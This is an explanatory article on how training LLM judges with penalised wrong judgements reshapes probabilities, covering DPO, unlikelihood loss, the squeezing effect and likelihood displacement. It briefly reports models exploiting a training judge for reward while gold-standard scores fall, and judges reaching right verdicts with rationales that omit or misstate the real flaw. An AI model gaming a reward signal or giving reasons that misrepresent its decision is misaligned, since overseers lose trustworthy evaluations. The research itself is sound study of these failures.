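# Training AI evaluators on wrong reasoning: what the penalty teaches and what it removes

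## What does it mean to train an evaluator on wrong reasoning?

An evaluator, or judge, is a language model that assesses the output of another model. Developers use evaluators to compare chatbots, filter data and supply the reward signal when training other models. Researchers also use the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" and "generative reward model" for much the same thing. Developers train many evaluators partly on mistakes, by collecting judgements that reached the wrong decision and training the model to make them less likely. This might teach the model to judge better, or it might only teach it to avoid the kind of text that appeared alongside wrong decisions.

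### What an evaluator reads and writes

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluator's input into an evaluation protocol (a description of the task plus the criteria), a user's request, and one or two responses to it. The evaluator usually writes out its reasoning, called a rationale, and then gives a verdict, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice of the better response. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), also includes rankings and labels. Below, "judgement" means the rationale and the verdict together, and the verdict is nearly always a choice between two responses.

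The older tool for this work is the scalar reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns a response into a single numerical score. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this approach because the score comes without reasons a person could check, and because the model easily picks up biases in its training data, such as a preference for long answers. The paper proposes Con-J, a judge that writes a rationale and then the number of the better answer.

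Another reason is that evaluators are used to train other models. Rules can check a program or a logic puzzle, but not a poem or a piece of advice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for the checkable tasks and a trained generative judge for the rest, with the judge's preference serving as the reward. The model in training is therefore rewarded for producing whatever the judge mistakes for quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this happening with ordinary judges. Models earned higher and higher rewards from the judge that trained them, then began to earn lower rewards from a separate gold-standard judge. Models trained by judges that reason at length scored very well with both their training judge and the gold-standard judge.

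### Raising and lowering probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole judgement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny: a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about one in 38,000. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

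log π(j | x) = log π(j₁ | x) + log π(j₂ | x, j₁) + … + log π(j_T | x, j₁, …, j_{T−1})

Here π is the model, x the input, j the judgement and T its length in tokens. Training that lowers the left side acts on every term on the right, including the terms for tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the sum. The developer supplies good judgements, and training raises the probability of each of their tokens in turn, which is why Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it a per-token update. SFT never shows the model anything to avoid, and Ye and colleagues think this handicaps a judge. "Answer 1 has a logical error, so 2 is better" can be correct for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another. A model that imitates both may mostly learn the wording, and not which answer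 to name in each case.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an evaluator with examples of judgements to avoid. Each training example pairs a preferred judgement with a rejected judgement of the same input, and the loss falls as the preferred one's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's. The loss compares this gap with the gap under a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it depends on how much the gap has changed since training began.

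Reinforcement learning doesn't require ready-made pairs. The model writes a judgement, and a rule gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, describe this as the dominant way to train judges. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several judgements of the same input, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. If six out of eight judgements reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.75. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right judgement a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training therefore pushes each wrong judgement down three times as hard as it pushes each right one up. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are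 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

All of these methods can use outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer or verdict was right, whereas process labels mark each step of the reasoning. Lambert describes this limitation of outcome labels in outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether a solution will end in the right answer. The developer gives every token in a solution the same label, so the labels don't mark errors in the reasoning.

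### How developers collect wrong judgements

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce point out that written critiques from people are expensive, so human-annotated datasets typically contain only verdicts. The rationales have to come from a model. The developer samples several of the model's judgements of the same input, keeps those whose verdict matches the label as positives, and treats the rest as negatives.

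For Con-J, Ye and colleagues drew eight judgements per input from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. A judgement that stated no clear preference also counted as a negative. Because all eight samples might favour the same answer, leaving no positive and negative to pair, they also prompted the model with hints. They truthfully told it which answer was better in one prompt, told it the opposite in another, and asked for a matching rationale each time. Some of Con-J's negatives are therefore defences of the worse answer that the model was instructed to write, rather than ordinary mistakes.

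The Salesforce team sampled 20 judgements per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained judges of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on the result, so the two smaller judges trained on a bigger model's errors instead of their own. *JURIST* (2026), which describes a judge for computer code, gets its labels by running the candidate programs against test cases. Its rejected judgements either pick the wrong program or contain a format error, so a badly formatted judgement can become a negative example even if its reasoning was good.

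In all these versions, the label is based on the verdict, but the penalty applies to the whole text. Wang and colleagues saw this mainly as a problem for learning the verdict. In their example of a critique, only a few tokens settle the decision and the rest make it read coherently, so a long critique dilutes the training signal on those few tokens. They therefore included examples with the critique removed, which made up 15% of their 680,000 preference pairs. This strengthens the signal about verdicts but doesn't help separate good reasons from bad ones. Hong and colleagues worry about the reasons, because the tokens where a judge chooses its criteria get the same credit as every other token, and that credit depends only on how the verdict came out.

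The practice is reasonably defensible because, over thousands of judgements, a sound step should appear more often before right verdicts than before wrong ones. Training updates should therefore favour it on average, even if many individual updates go the wrong way. How well this works depends on how closely correct verdicts are linked to good reasoning. The link is weak for a judge choosing between two answers, since a random guess is right half the time, whereas a model that reasons badly about a maths problem will seldom reach the right number by luck.

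### A right verdict with the wrong reasons

Ye and colleagues print a judgement by Con-J that shows the looseness. In the problem being judged, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. The task is to find the average they need over the last two days. They have built 1,050 metres, so 950 remain, or 475 a day. Answer 1 sets up the correct expression but miscalculates the remainder as 1,400 metres and gets 700 a day. Answer 2 gets the correct figure of 475.

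Con-J picks Answer 2, which is correct. Its rationale describes Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and credits Answer 2 with a slightly simplified expression and a correct result. By this account, both answers are right and Answer 2 is a little neater. The rationale never mentions the 1,400, so it omits the error that decides between them.

A filter that looks only at verdicts would keep this judgement as a positive. Compare it with two others, both invented here for the purpose:

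- Invented, with sound reasons and the right verdict: "Three days at 350 metres is 1,050, which leaves 950. Answer 1 has 1,400 left, so its 700 is wrong. Answer 2 halves 950 and gets 475. Better answer: 2."
- Invented, with mostly sound reasons and the wrong verdict: "Three days at 350 metres is 1,050, which leaves 950, or 475 a day. One answer botches the subtraction and ends up with 700. That is Answer 2. Better answer: 1."

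The invented judgement with the wrong verdict is nearly all sound, since it does the arithmetic and finds the flaw but attributes it to the wrong answer. The filter makes it a negative example. If DPO pairs it with the invented sound judgement, the harm is limited, because both open with the same words and the increase and decrease in the probability of those words cancel out. If DPO pairs it with Con-J's judgement instead, the two have no shared opening to cancel, so training favours a rationale that praises neatness over one that does the subtraction.

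Con-J's judgement is not an isolated case. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, a pair of responses to a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the response that human experts preferred. o3 explained that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini cited the chosen response's emoji and its heading, which included the words "Under 100 Characters". Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call a correct choice made for a bad reason "spurious correctness". In their example, a user is upset and the judge prefers the kind reply because it has bullet points.

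### Three things the penalty could teach

At best, the judge learns to find the flaw that decides between two answers. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a difference between answers as material if it bears on factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement of the task. Length, decoration and filler are immaterial unless the user asked for them. In the example, the 1,400 is material and the neatness is not, so a judge that has learned to look for material differences does the subtraction next time.

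A second possibility is that the judge only learns to avoid the wording of rejected rationales. This requires the negatives to have distinctive wording, because the penalty won't suppress a phrase that is equally common in good and bad judgements. Some negatives may well meet this condition. A model defending an answer on false instructions could write more vaguely than it does when the instructions are true, and a format error is purely a surface feature.

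Training could also improve the verdicts without changing the reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, divide sound evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the answers compare on each, and how to combine those comparisons into a verdict. A label on the verdict supervises only the last, so the judge can pick a winner based on something else, such as length or style, and then produce reasons to fit. Con-J's verdicts on maths became far more accurate with training, but it still wrote the judgement above.

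The three possibilities make different predictions.

| What the judge learns | Verdicts on new data | The reasons it gives | Do the reasons support the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find the deciding flaw | Better, including on unfamiliar tasks and where the wrong answer looks nicer | They name the flaw more often | Yes: with the verdict covered up, a reader could supply it |
| To avoid rejected wording | Little or no gain beyond data like the training set | Old phrases disappear, and the same errors return in new words | No more often than before |
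| Better verdicts only | Better on similar data; elsewhere it depends on what the judge is really going by | No sounder than before | Often not: more right verdicts rest on reasons that would not justify them |

It is hard to predict how a judge will perform on new data when training has improved only its verdicts and not its rationales. If the judge relies on formatting, its accuracy will collapse wherever the correct answer is the badly formatted one. But the network might instead detect the faulty subtraction internally without writing it down. Its verdicts could then carry over to new problems, though its rationales would still be useless for checking them.

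This makes the usual measurement weak. Lai and colleagues observe that training and evaluation of these judges normally stop at the verdict label, and a rise in accuracy on familiar data is about as consistent with a judge that has found a shortcut as with one that finds flaws. A better test uses pairs where the flaw and the shortcut point to different answers. For example, the soldiers' question could be given with the 475 set out clumsily and the 700 in tidy steps. A judge that relies on neatness would pick 700, so a judge that picks 475 passes. It may still have caught the error without mentioning it, and someone has to read the rationale to check.

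## When a wrong trace is penalised on its own, where does its probability go?

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when a penalty makes one token less likely, other tokens must gain the probability it loses. Whether the judge improves depends on which tokens gain it.

The simplest case is to penalise wrong traces without pairing them with right ones. Developers have two main losses for this. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token to avoid. The other loss is log p, and researchers often call minimising it gradient ascent because it runs supervised fine-tuning backwards. The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on tokens with high probability, while gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens with low probability.

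### A loss designed for repetitive text

The unlikelihood loss predates language-model judges, and its early results are dated because they come from models that are tiny by current standards. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves. When their ordinary model continued a passage about the languages in a song, it alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian", then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. They blamed the usual training objective, which focuses on predicting the next word of human text and doesn't account for what happens when a model writes a long passage by itself.

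The method penalised words in two phases. During ordinary training, it penalised every word that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. Then, in a phase of 1,500 updates, the model wrote 100-word continuations, and about half the updates penalised any word that was part of a repeated phrase. In the ordinary model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. After both phases, the figure was 5.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the ordinary model's 82% of the time.

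Repetition is a nearly ideal target for a penalty because a program can find the repeated words and almost any other word would be an improvement.

Contradictions are harder, because no single word in them has to be wrong. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as consistent, neutral or contradictory. They trained a dialogue model on the first two kinds and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictions. Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral sentences 36.7, which means the model gave contradictions the higher probability. Li and colleagues attributed this partly to the many words a contradiction shares with the sentence it contradicts. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, while that of neutral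 sentences was 39.4. Given a neutral sentence and a contradiction, the model now gave the higher probability to the neutral one 78% of the time, up from 18%.

In one of their examples, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the previous speaker didn't like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the previous speaker did. A model that had only learned to avoid the phrase would avoid it in both contexts. The penalty can't be credited with the whole effect, though, because the training data included about 310,000 consistent or neutral pairs as well as 110,000 contradictions.

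Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied the loss to negation. BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, often completed "The capital of Cuba is not ___" with "Havana". They gave it a sentence such as "Humans have a rational soul", followed by its negation with the last word missing, and penalised the model for predicting "soul". A second loss kept its predictions from changing on sentences without negation. Averaged over four sets of negated facts, the model ranked the forbidden word first 4% of the time, down from 9%, and its recall of the original facts hardly changed. The test measures only whether the forbidden word still ranks first, not what replaced it.

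### How hard each loss pushes

Before choosing a token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Let k be the penalised token. Raising its own logit slightly increases p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k). Raising another token's logit z_i decreases p_k at the rate p_k p_i. The unlikelihood loss changes with p_k at the rate 1/(1 − p_k), so by the chain rule a training step of size η changes the logits as follows:

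- penalised token: z_k falls by η p_k
- every other token: z_i rises by η p_k p_i / (1 − p_k)

Log p_k changes with p_k at the rate 1/p_k, so a step that minimises it gives:

- penalised token: z_k falls by η (1 − p_k)
- every other token: z_i rises by η p_i

The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on a token that the model was nearly sure of, and the push fades as the token becomes less likely. Minimising log p instead pushes harder as the token becomes less likely. In reinforcement learning, giving wrong answers a reward of −1 amounts, on average, to minimising a third loss, p itself.

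| Loss to minimise | Push on the penalised logit | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.60 | At p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The invented judgement about the soldiers did the arithmetic correctly but attributed the mistake to the wrong answer. Suppose the model gave each arithmetic token a probability of 0.98 and the wrong "2" in "That is Answer 2" a probability of 0.20. The unlikelihood loss pushes each arithmetic token down by 0.98 and the "2" by 0.20, while minimising log p pushes them down by 0.02 and 0.80. Minimising log p targets the error better here, but only because the model gave the error a low probability. When a judge gives an error a high probability, the unlikelihood loss pushes it down harder than minimising log p does.

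Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) train maths solvers to move away from deliberately careless reasoning. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, they object to the unlikelihood loss for a related reason. They write that it triggers "gradient explosions" on tokens such as punctuation, where p is close to 1. The loss does go to infinity as p approaches 1, but the gradient on the logits doesn't. The softmax contributes a factor of p(1 − p), which cancels the 1/(1 − p) from the loss and leaves p, as the paper's own appendix shows. The gradient is therefore never more than 1. Supervised fine-tuning pushes just as hard on a token to which the model gave a very low probability. A program can still report an infinite loss if it rounds 1 − p down to zero, but that is an error of arithmetic precision.

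Pei and colleagues are right in their milder complaint that the penalty pushes hardest on commas and stock phrases that have nothing to do with the error. Besides choosing which tokens to penalise, they replace the loss with 1/(2 − p), whose push peaks at 1/8 when p is two-thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) prefers the unlikelihood loss partly because minimising log p has a "divergent gradient". The gradient diverges with respect to p, but its size with respect to the token's logit never exceeds 1. The problem is that it stays close to 1 even when the token's probability is almost zero. Because the loss has no lower bound, training can keep lowering the logit indefinitely, and each step also moves the other logits.

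Ni and colleagues write the unlikelihood loss for a whole trace at once, whereas Welleck and colleagues applied it to each token. The whole-trace version multiplies the gradient of log π by π/(1 − π), where π is the probability of the entire trace. For a trace of a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each, this makes the penalty about 38,000 times weaker than minimising log π. The token-level version pushes down the logit of every token in the same trace with a gradient of 0.9. Anyone comparing results from "unlikelihood training" needs to know which version the developers used.

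The same paper works out what happens to a sound opening that appears equally often in right and wrong traces. If α is the weight on the penalty and 1 − α the weight on learning from right traces, the opening's probability settles at 1 − α. A penalty weight of 0.1 would leave it at 90%. This is one reason to keep the penalty small. A judge's rationales probably share many openings, since most begin by describing the task and the two answers.

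### Neither loss names a replacement

These losses differ in strength, but they all move the logits in exactly the same direction because they depend only on p_k. They lower the penalised logit and raise every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability, regardless of which token is correct.

Two examples with invented probabilities illustrate the consequences. Each takes one step of size 1 and assumes the logits can move independently. Real training changes weights that many predictions share, so the numbers are only a guide to the tendency.

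In the first case, the penalised token is the most likely one, with probability 0.60, and the other tokens have probabilities 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Minimising log p lowers the penalised logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.402, 0.405, 0.087 and 0.020. Dividing these by their sum, 0.914, gives new probabilities of 0.44, 0.44, 0.09 and 0.02. Most of the probability the penalised token lost has gone to the second most likely token.

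In the second case, the penalised token starts with a probability of only 0.02. The penalty lowers its logit by 0.98 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. After renormalising, the most likely token rises from 0.70 to 0.81, while the correct token falls from 0.20 to 0.14, the penalised token from 0.02 to 0.004, and a fourth token from 0.08 to 0.05.

| Token | Before | After one step on log p | After one unlikelihood step |
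|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalised token is likely** | | | |
| Penalised | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Runner-up | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Penalised token is rare** | | | |
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.703 |
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.199 |
| Penalised | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.079 |

The correct token lost nearly a third of its probability although nothing penalised it. Its logit rose, but its probability fell because the logit of the most likely token rose much more. The most likely token gained about 0.106 in probability, of which only 0.016 came from the penalised token. The unlikelihood loss has the same effect on the correct token, but the effect is negligible.

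When a small step penalises token k, any other token i gains probability if p_i + p_k is greater than Σ p_j², the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, and loses it otherwise. That sum is also the average probability of a token sampled from the model. In the first example the sum is 0.46, and every unpenalised token gains. In the second it is 0.54, and only the favourite gains, since the correct token's total is just 0.20 + 0.02. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability, so a small penalty on the model's favourite token never takes probability from any other token.

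Hosseini and colleagues' BERT predictions show replacements of this sort in a real model. For "iOS is not developed by ___", "Apple" fell from about 17% to 5% and "Microsoft" took first place. This is acceptable because any other company makes the sentence true. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", "vain", "error" and "doubt" replaced "Paris". These are idiomatic endings but have nothing to do with where Nodier died. The iOS example also shows the limits of treating logits as free. "Google" was slightly ahead of "Microsoft" before training, and would have stayed ahead if both had risen proportionally.

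### The squeezing effect

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the pattern in the rare-token example the squeezing effect, based on analysis developed with Danica Sutherland. A penalty can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the total that softmax divides by. Because the exponential function is steeper at higher values, raising the most likely token's logit increases that total more than raising any other logit by the same amount.

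Ren shows that penalising a single token always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely remaining token. Among the other tokens, likely ones usually gain and unlikely ones usually lose. This shift towards likely tokens is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on one option, and stronger still when the penalised token was already improbable. Language models are often sure of their next token, so both conditions are easy to meet when somebody penalises text that the model would hardly ever have written.

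Repeating the penalty makes this much worse. Continuing the rare-token example for three steps on log p leaves the favourite at 0.95 and the correct token at 0.04. The penalised token has fallen to about 0.0001 but is still pushed down at almost full strength. By contrast, three unlikelihood steps leave the correct token at 0.196.

Ren checked the one-step predictions in a logistic regression, where the inputs stay fixed and only the final layer learns. Ren then ran a slightly richer experiment with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a model that predicted each token from the one before it. All the training sequences, positive and negative, were drawn uniformly at random, so there was nothing to learn from the difference between them. Training on positives alone flattened the model's predictions, while adding negatives of equal strength made them noticeably more peaked. This is good evidence that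 the method itself can sharpen a distribution, but we can't infer from a 16-token toy model how large the effect is in a judge. Ren also reports that probability gathers on the top-ranked tokens of small language models during DPO training.

### When the penalty spreads probability instead

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, start from nearly the same algebra but reach a much more positive conclusion. They trained two Qwen models on maths problems, in some runs using only the model's own wrong solutions, and found that accuracy improved. They suggest that the penalty removes a wrong step and redistributes its probability among alternatives that were already plausible under the model.

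A loss that penalises p, the probability the model gives a token, pushes down that token's logit with strength p(1 − p). This push is small for tokens that the model is nearly certain of, so the penalty largely spares grammar and common phrases. It is also small for rare tokens, which avoids the worst of the squeezing effect, where penalising an unlikely token moves probability mostly to the token the model already favours. Once the model stops making a mistake, it generates no more wrong solutions of that kind, so the penalty stops.

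Their measurements agree with this. They tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. Training only on wrong solutions kept entropy close to the original model's throughout, while training only on right solutions made it drop quickly. In the worked examples, one step on log p raises entropy from 0.95 to 1.03 when the penalised token is the favourite, and lowers it from 0.85 to 0.62 when the penalised token is rare. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since they describe the same rule applied to different tokens.

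Zhu and colleagues call the redistribution "soft", which slightly understates the change. Even in the favourable example, the runner-up goes from 3.75 to 4.7 times as likely as the third token. The penalty keeps the model's ranking of the alternatives and widens the gaps between them.

They also argue that the analysis extends to GRPO and to PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, because neither reverses the direction of the push. That is correct, but both methods change the size of the push. They divide a token's probability by its value when the model wrote the sample. This cancels a factor of p, so a freshly sampled token gets a push of 1 − p, which is nearly the full force for a rare token in a wrong trace. Rare tokens are instead protected because a model seldom samples them, and because both methods stop pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by a set fraction since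 sampling.

### What decides between the two

The effect therefore depends partly on whether the model was likely to write the penalised text, which is much more likely with on-policy training. On-policy training has a further advantage when the updates are averaged over many wrong traces. If a fraction q_i of the penalised traces continue with token i at a given point, minimising log p changes each logit by η(p_i − q_i) on average. When the model wrote the traces itself and the choice of token at that point is unrelated to the verdict, q equals p and the average change is zero. The average update lowers a token's logit only if the token appears more often before wrong verdicts than it does in general.

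This argument makes the defence of outcome labels precise, but it fails when another model wrote the wrong judgements, because q then also reflects how that model writes. Training on those judgements alone would push the judge away from the other model's favourite phrases, whether or not those phrases ever led to an error. The unlikelihood loss lacks the cancellation even on-policy, because it pushes harder on likely tokens and so makes harmless common wording less likely.

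The outcome also depends on whether the model's next most likely option is right. If it is another mistake, the penalty makes that mistake more likely, and training can penalise it only after the model writes it. Maths with a strong model is a favourable case. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the problems in the MATH test set on a single attempt and 97% within 256 attempts, so its alternatives nearly always included a right solution. Zhu and colleagues recommend their variant of the method for models with strong existing knowledge.

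Both situations occur in the text a judge writes when it compares two answers. The verdict effectively has only two options, so taking probability from the wrong one gives it to the right one. In the rationale, the probability may go to another wrong word instead. Suppose a judge writes "Answer 1 is accurate" about an answer that contains a subtraction error, and its options for the last word were "accurate" at 0.50, "correct" at 0.35, "clear" at 0.13 and "wrong" at 0.02. One gradient step to lower log p for "accurate" cuts its probability to 0.31 and raises "correct" to 0.51. "Wrong", the only true option, rises from 0.020 to 0.021.

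## Can contrasting right and wrong traces make the right one less likely?

Yes, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong traces. That gap can widen while the right trace becomes less likely and some third response gains the probability. Pairing a wrong trace with a right one therefore doesn't guarantee that the right one replaces it, and neither does penalizing the wrong trace alone.

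### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Let y⁺ be the preferred response to an input x, y⁻ the rejected one and π_ref the frozen reference model. Since training began, the gap in log-probability has grown by

m = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

loss = −log σ(βm)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that developers often set to 0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Its gradient is

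−β σ(−βm) × [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket combines supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response with gradient ascent on the rejected one, at equal strength. The factor in front is a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. With β at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05, falls to 0.027 when the gap has grown by 10, and is below 0.001 when it has grown by 50. This shrinking weight is DPO's main protection against the runaway penalty that comes from minimising log p alone.

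However, the weight depends only on the gap, not on how likely the rejected response was initially. The penalty still starts at full strength even if another model wrote the rejected judgement and the judge would hardly ever have produced it.

Suppose a judge gives a right judgement a log-probability of −100 and a wrong one −105. Training could end in either of these ways:

| | Before | Right one rises | Both fall |
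|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right judgement | −100 | −90 | −110 |
| Log-probability of the wrong judgement | −105 | −125 | −145 |
| Growth of the gap, m | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The loss is the same in both outcomes. In the last column, though, the right judgement is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern likelihood displacement, defined as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

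### How the preferred response can fall

If the logits can move independently, as the previous section assumed, DPO on a single token can't cause displacement. Raising log p for the preferred token and lowering it for the rejected one would each change every other token's logit, but these changes cancel. The preferred logit rises and the rejected logit falls by the same amount, so the preferred token must gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a network in which only the final layer is trained, on one prompt with one-token responses.

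Real training also changes the earlier layers, which summarise the text so far in a vector h, called the hidden embedding. The final layer stores a vector W_z, called the unembedding, for each token z. The token's logit is the inner product W_z · h. DPO moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in a similar direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

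An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each word's vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so training lowers h. If h falls by 0.5, the logit of "Never" falls by 1.5, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting probabilities of 0.80 for "No", 0.15 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" become 0.63, 0.07 and 0.29. The DPO loss has improved, because "No" has gone from about five times as likely as "Never" to nearly nine times. But the model has mostly learned to be less negative, so "No" has also become less likely, and the probability that "No" and "Never" lost has gone to "Yes".

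The example leaves out the update to the tokens' own vectors, which makes "No" more likely. Razin and colleagues' full expression includes both effects, and displacement occurs when the effect through h is larger. This is more likely when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, and when the vectors of other probable tokens point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. That difference can be nearly perpendicular to the preferred token's own vector. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the part of "No" minus "Never" perpendicular to "No" was about 20 times as long as the part along it.

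### One prompt and one token

Other researchers had noticed that preferred responses lose probability under DPO. They attributed this to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues tested whether this displacement requires any of these. They used prompts that ask a model whether it would make a given statement, such as that the ends justify the means. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with a single token as each response. They repeated this with ten prompts per setting and kept the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

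| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" or "Never" in single runs |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", then other spellings of "no" |
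| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Spellings of "no"; "yes" or "Yeah" in a few runs |

The most striking change in the table is harmless. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but by the end of training the probability of a lower-case "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a space in front and by 0.26 without one, so the model still agreed with the statement.

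OLMo's switch from "No" to "Yes" was harmful but brief. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the biggest gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. After 25 steps, it had dropped out of the top three, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. The early steps are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, because preference training usually shows a model each pair once or twice, not 100 times in a row.

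The result also depends on the model. When Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the probability of "Yes" rose in Gemma but not in OLMo. These experiments show that one pair of one-token responses is enough to cause displacement, including the catastrophic kind, but they don't indicate much about how often catastrophic displacement happens.

### Measuring similarity with the CHES score

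With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token matter as well. If the model computes similar embeddings while reading the two responses, a push against a token in one also affects the other. Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

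CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖² = H⁺ · (H⁻ − H⁺)

A higher score means more similar responses and predicts more displacement. The exact theory multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, a rough approximation, since about 69% were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

The approximation still predicted displacement well. The researchers scored the pairs in two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and selected groups of 512 pairs at five levels from the lowest score to the highest. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the displacement exactly. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and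 the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, two simpler measures, predicted almost nothing. Two responses can therefore look alike without causing displacement, and a developer needs the model's embeddings to identify the pairs that do cause it.

Length has a large effect on the score. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. If every embedding were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 100 tokens paired with a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 50 = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues use a length-corrected version to choose which pairs to drop, since the raw score would mostly remove pairs with long rejected responses.

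### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

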